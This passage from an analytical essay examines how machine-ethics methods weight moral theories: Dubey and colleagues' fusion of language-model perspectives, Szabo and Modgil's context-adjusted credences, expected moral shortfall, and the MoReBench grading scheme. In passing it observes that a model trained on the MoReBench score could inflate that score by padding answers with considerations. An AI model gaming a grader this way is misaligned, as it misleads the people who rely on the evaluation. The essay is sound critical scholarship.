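1. Measure how much each pair of answers differs. The measure, called Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical answers.
2. Give each perspective a credibility inversely proportional to its average divergence from the others.
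3. Multiply the credibility by e^H, where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Rescale the results to sum to one, and use them as weights in an average of the five answers.
4. Combine this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a formula from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. When all the probabilities belong to single actions, as here, this amounts to raising each to the fifth power and rescaling.

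The second step penalises dissent heavily. Suppose four perspectives give identical answers and the fifth diverges from them by d. Each of the four has an average divergence of d/4, because three of its four comparisons are zero, while the dissenter's average is d. Each of the four therefore gets four times the dissenter's credibility, which leaves the dissenter with 1/17 of the total, or about 6 per cent, instead of an equal share of 20 per cent. Since d cancels out, a slight disagreement lowers the dissenter's credibility as much as a complete one.

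The third step penalises certainty. With natural logarithms, it multiplies a perspective's credibility by two if the perspective is evenly split between two actions, but by little more than one if it is almost sure. A deontologist therefore loses influence by firmly ruling out an action.

In the rescue, suppose four perspectives lean slightly towards searching on and deontology strongly favours obeying the victim's order.

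| | Search on | Obey |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four perspectives | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Deontology | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Plain average of all five | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average with the fusion weights | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Final reward, after Dempster's rule | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Obeying scores slightly higher under the plain average, but searching scores much higher under the fused reward, where deontology's weight has fallen to just under 4 per cent. Dubey and colleagues state that the method reduces the influence of conflicting evidence. But nobody chose the 4 per cent, which does not appear in any setting and will be different in the next situation.

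A moral perspective may disagree with four others because it is the only one that takes account of a refusal or a broken promise. A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken, because all five measure the same thing. The agreement of the other four perspectives is also weak evidence when one language model wrote all the answers, since it may have made the same mistake in each. If the programmer adds a sixth perspective that agrees with the majority, the dissenting perspective's credibility drops from 1/17 to 1/26, although nobody has found a new argument against it.

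Dubey and colleagues tested the method on two simple tasks. In one, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should comfort five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. With the fused reward, the robot learned to do this almost perfectly, but it did better with a hand-written reward that added a point for each crying baby it comforted and subtracted one for each sleeping baby it woke. Some of the language model's errors had nothing to do with ethics. It sometimes correctly identified a sleeping baby to the right and classified waking the baby as wrong, then recommended going right because the milk was in that direction.

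The other task shows how strongly an exchange rate can shape behaviour. A car on a five-lane road has to avoid collisions, keep to its lane where it can, and rescue elderly women trapped in the traffic, which it does by driving through their positions. A hand-written reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change, so one rescue made up for twenty lane changes. The car trained on this reward made the most rescues, but it changed lanes excessively and had many more collisions. The car trained on the fused reward made fewer rescues and kept closer to its original task. It still rescued more people than a car trained on simulated human feedback, which came from a program that followed ethical rules.

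Other ways of combining the five answers, such as majority vote or a plain average, also changed what the agents did. No single simple method was the closest to the fused reward on every measure. When the language model answered only as a consequentialist, the car mostly stayed in its lane and rescued fewer people than under the other perspectives. A consequentialist might defend this if collisions are bad enough, but a programmer who raised the consequentialist weight to get more rescues would have got fewer.

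### A choice that every theory ranks lower

In Dubey and colleagues' method, the weight of a perspective changes with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue for some change of this kind and let the weights differ even between the options in a single choice. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save either a scarce supply of insulin or an unconscious patient. The insulin may save many lives, but only if the blockade continues, and the robot lacks the computing power to predict that reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in a theory for the options it cannot evaluate well.

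This can make the robot choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which uses rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. Both rank the left room higher. Act utilitarianism rates the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the two-level theory rates them 4 and 3.

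The robot can't calculate well, so it multiplies the credence behind every calculated rating by 0.1. Only the two-level theory's rating for the right room keeps its full credence, because it comes from a rule about saving lives. The robot then rescales the credences for each room to sum to one:

Left room: 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

Right room: 0.06 and 0.4 become 0.13 and 0.87, so the score is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

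The robot goes to the right room. This violates weak Pareto, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such violations, including maximising expected choiceworthiness with either of their two rules for adjusting credences.

They defend the result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. By their account, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to enter. The analogy seems to weaken their defence, because people usually take the Berkeley case to show that the department figures are the fair comparison and the overall figure misleads. Here the comparisons within each theory correspond to the departments,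 and both favour the left room.

The result also depends on where the two-level theory's scale puts zero. If we subtract 3 from both of its ratings, they become 1 and 0, the same as the utilitarian ratings. The left room then scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot's choice fails the test of invariance. For an ordinary weighted sum, the theories' scales need only a common unit, but when the weights differ between options, the scales also need a common zero.

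Szabo and Modgil are right that a robot should not trust predictions it cannot make well. But a utilitarian who can't tell how long the blockade will last would lower the rating of the left room according to the chance that the insulin will not be needed, without becoming less confident in utilitarianism.

### Training against the worst cases

An agent that maximises an average score can accept a few terrible acts in exchange for many good ones. A program whose five decisions have ethics scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and −4 averages 2. Another with scores of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 averages only 1.6, though it never does anything bad. Aijaz and colleagues try to guard against this with expected moral shortfall, which they adapt from expected shortfall, a bank's average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. By this measure the second program is better, because the worst fifth of its decisions averages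 1, compared with −4 for the first program.

During training, the neural network minimises a total loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × expected moral shortfall

Here λ sets how much the moral term counts, and θ sets what share of the worst cases it covers. The table gives the percentage of decisions each version got right, apparently measured against the original decisions in the data.

| | University admissions | Loans |
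|---|---|---|
| Neural network without the moral term | 98.3 | 91.9 |
| With the moral term, θ = 0.05 | 97.4 | 91.0 |
| With the moral term, θ = 0.08 | 94.1 | 89.0 |
| With the moral term, θ = 1 | 58.2 | 79.5 |
| Ethics score overrides the network | 57.9 | 69.5 |

The figures show only that the ethics score often disagrees with the original decisions. Aijaz and colleagues expect the override to provide the highest ethical competence and treat the loss of accuracy as a trade-off, but a wrong score would lower accuracy too, and the tests include no independent measure of whether the new decisions are morally better. The printed formula also needs correcting because it divides by 1 − θ, which is zero in the run with θ = 1.

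Even a correct version would only stop good cases from making up for bad ones. Within each case, the weighted sum would still let high ratings offset low ones. With equal weights, the well-meant atrocity rated 5, 1 and 5 scores as high as a decent rescue, so it would not be among the worst cases and the moral term would do nothing to prevent it.

The ratings in the admissions example also overlap heavily. The consequentialist rating for the severity of a rejection is the average of two academic marks. The virtue ethics rating for the principles upheld averages the same two marks with the personal statement and the letters of recommendation. If a user moved weight from consequentialism to virtue ethics, most of it would still fall on those two marks. The deontological rating is supposed to reflect the intention of whoever acts, which here is the university, but it measures the applicant's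 personal statement and research experience.

### Scores for moral reasoning

Developers also need scores to decide whether a language model is fit to give moral advice. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people may disagree about what that answer should be. Only ten tested whether a verdict was within the range of reasonable ones. Snoswell and colleagues add that developers can also use a good evaluation to train a model, by rewarding answers that score well. The model would then learn any faults in the scoring.

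*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, avoids reference verdicts by grading the reasoning. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria, such as mentioning a relevant consideration or not recommending anything illegal. They gave each criterion a weight from −3 for a critically damaging feature to +3 for a critically important one. Another language model judges which criteria a response meets. According to the paper's description, a response that has all the desired features and none of the damaging ones gets 100, and the reverse gets 0. This is in effect

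score = 100 × weight of satisfied criteria / weight of all criteria

where every weight counts by its size, and a response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault.

The weights again imply exchange rates. A response that commits a critically damaging fault loses three units but can regain them by mentioning one "important" and one "slightly important" consideration. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations and 8 per cent concern avoiding harmful advice, so a model can gain far more by listing considerations than by being harmless.

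Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour a particular verdict. But if good arguments by experts get little more than half marks, a model trained to maximise the score could score higher by adding considerations that a sensible adviser would leave out.

*MoReBench* compares five families of models, and the largest model did not have the best reasoning score in any of them. The paper suggests that smaller models spell out more steps, and that longer reasoning gives the judge more to credit. A second version of the score corrects for length by multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by the average length in characters. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Which model counts as the best reasoner therefore depends on how much weight brevity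 gets relative to completeness.

The length correction can make the ranking depend on where the scale puts zero. The printed formula gives −1 for an unsatisfied criterion, so its scores run from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 100. Without the correction, the ranking is the same on either scale. But suppose one model satisfies 60 per cent of the weight in 1,000 characters and another satisfies 80 per cent in 2,000. On the scale from 0 to 100, their corrected scores are 60 and 40, so the shorter answer ranks higher. On the scale from −1 to 1, they are 0.2 and 0.3, so the longer answer ranks higher.

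The published results by type of criterion also allow a rough check on the weights. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 82.5 per cent of the criteria for harmlessness, against 72 per cent for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b. GPT-oss-120b did much better on helpfulness, with 49.2 per cent against 32.3. If each type counts in proportion to its number of criteria, GPT-oss-120b leads by 50.1 to 49.0. If harmlessness counts for a fifth of the total and the other types keep their proportions, Claude Opus 4.1 leads by 53.4 to 53.0. Such small gaps may mean little, particularly as GPT-oss-120b was also the judge. Claude Sonnet 4, however, did better than all three Gemini 2.5 models on every type, so changing the weights of the types could not reverse that order.

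A low score may also reflect the task more than the model's understanding. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had models write the grading criteria for 100 of these dilemmas instead of answering them. The best models' lists contained 89 per cent of the considerations in the experts' lists. When asked for a list, models seem able to name most of what the experts look for, which would make this part of the score the easiest to raise by training.

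### Who answers for the weights

The best practical argument for a composite score is that people can inspect its weights. Anyone who reads the driving reward can see the 400 and the 20, work out that a rescue is worth twenty lane changes, and demand a different ratio. Nobody can do this for the 4 per cent that the fusion method gave deontology. Pflanzer and colleagues go further and make a human overseer answerable for the rescue robot's weights. Responsibility is harder to assign when the weights arise inside a program. Dubey and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the developers, the organisation that uses the system or the model itself is responsible.

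An overseer inspecting a system with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also needs to know what the ratings mean, which program produced them and whether their scale depends on the other options being rated. If the system learns, the overseer has to watch its behaviour too. Training uses the weights to shape what a robot does, but the finished robot may not contain them, and if it works in a building unlike those it trained in, it may do things that would have scored badly.

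It is less clear that making someone answerable for the score gives it more meaning. Suppose a fire chief approves weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the robot obeys its order and leaves two people in the rubble. Their families at least know whom to ask. But if the chief replies only that these were the approved weights, the families learn who approved them and not why they were better than any others the chief could have approved.

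The chief might instead reply that people will refuse help from robots that override them, so disobedience will cause more deaths in the long run than it prevents. The families can look for evidence about this. If people turn out to accept such robots, the chief loses this reason for the weights. If the chief is right, the families can still ask whether future victims justify leaving these two behind. Either way, they are now arguing about something that could show the weights to be mistaken, and whether anyone signed anything makes no difference to the argument.

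Naming a responsible person helps because somebody then has to give such reasons and listen to replies. It achieves little if the designer thinks a different choice would be an alternative and not an error. Aijaz and colleagues take this view of how they turn data into moral ratings. Yet they also write that real applications would need ethicists to choose the ratings and the weights, which suggests that some choices are better than others. An ethicist who chooses them should be able to say in advance what kind of case or finding would make them change a weight.
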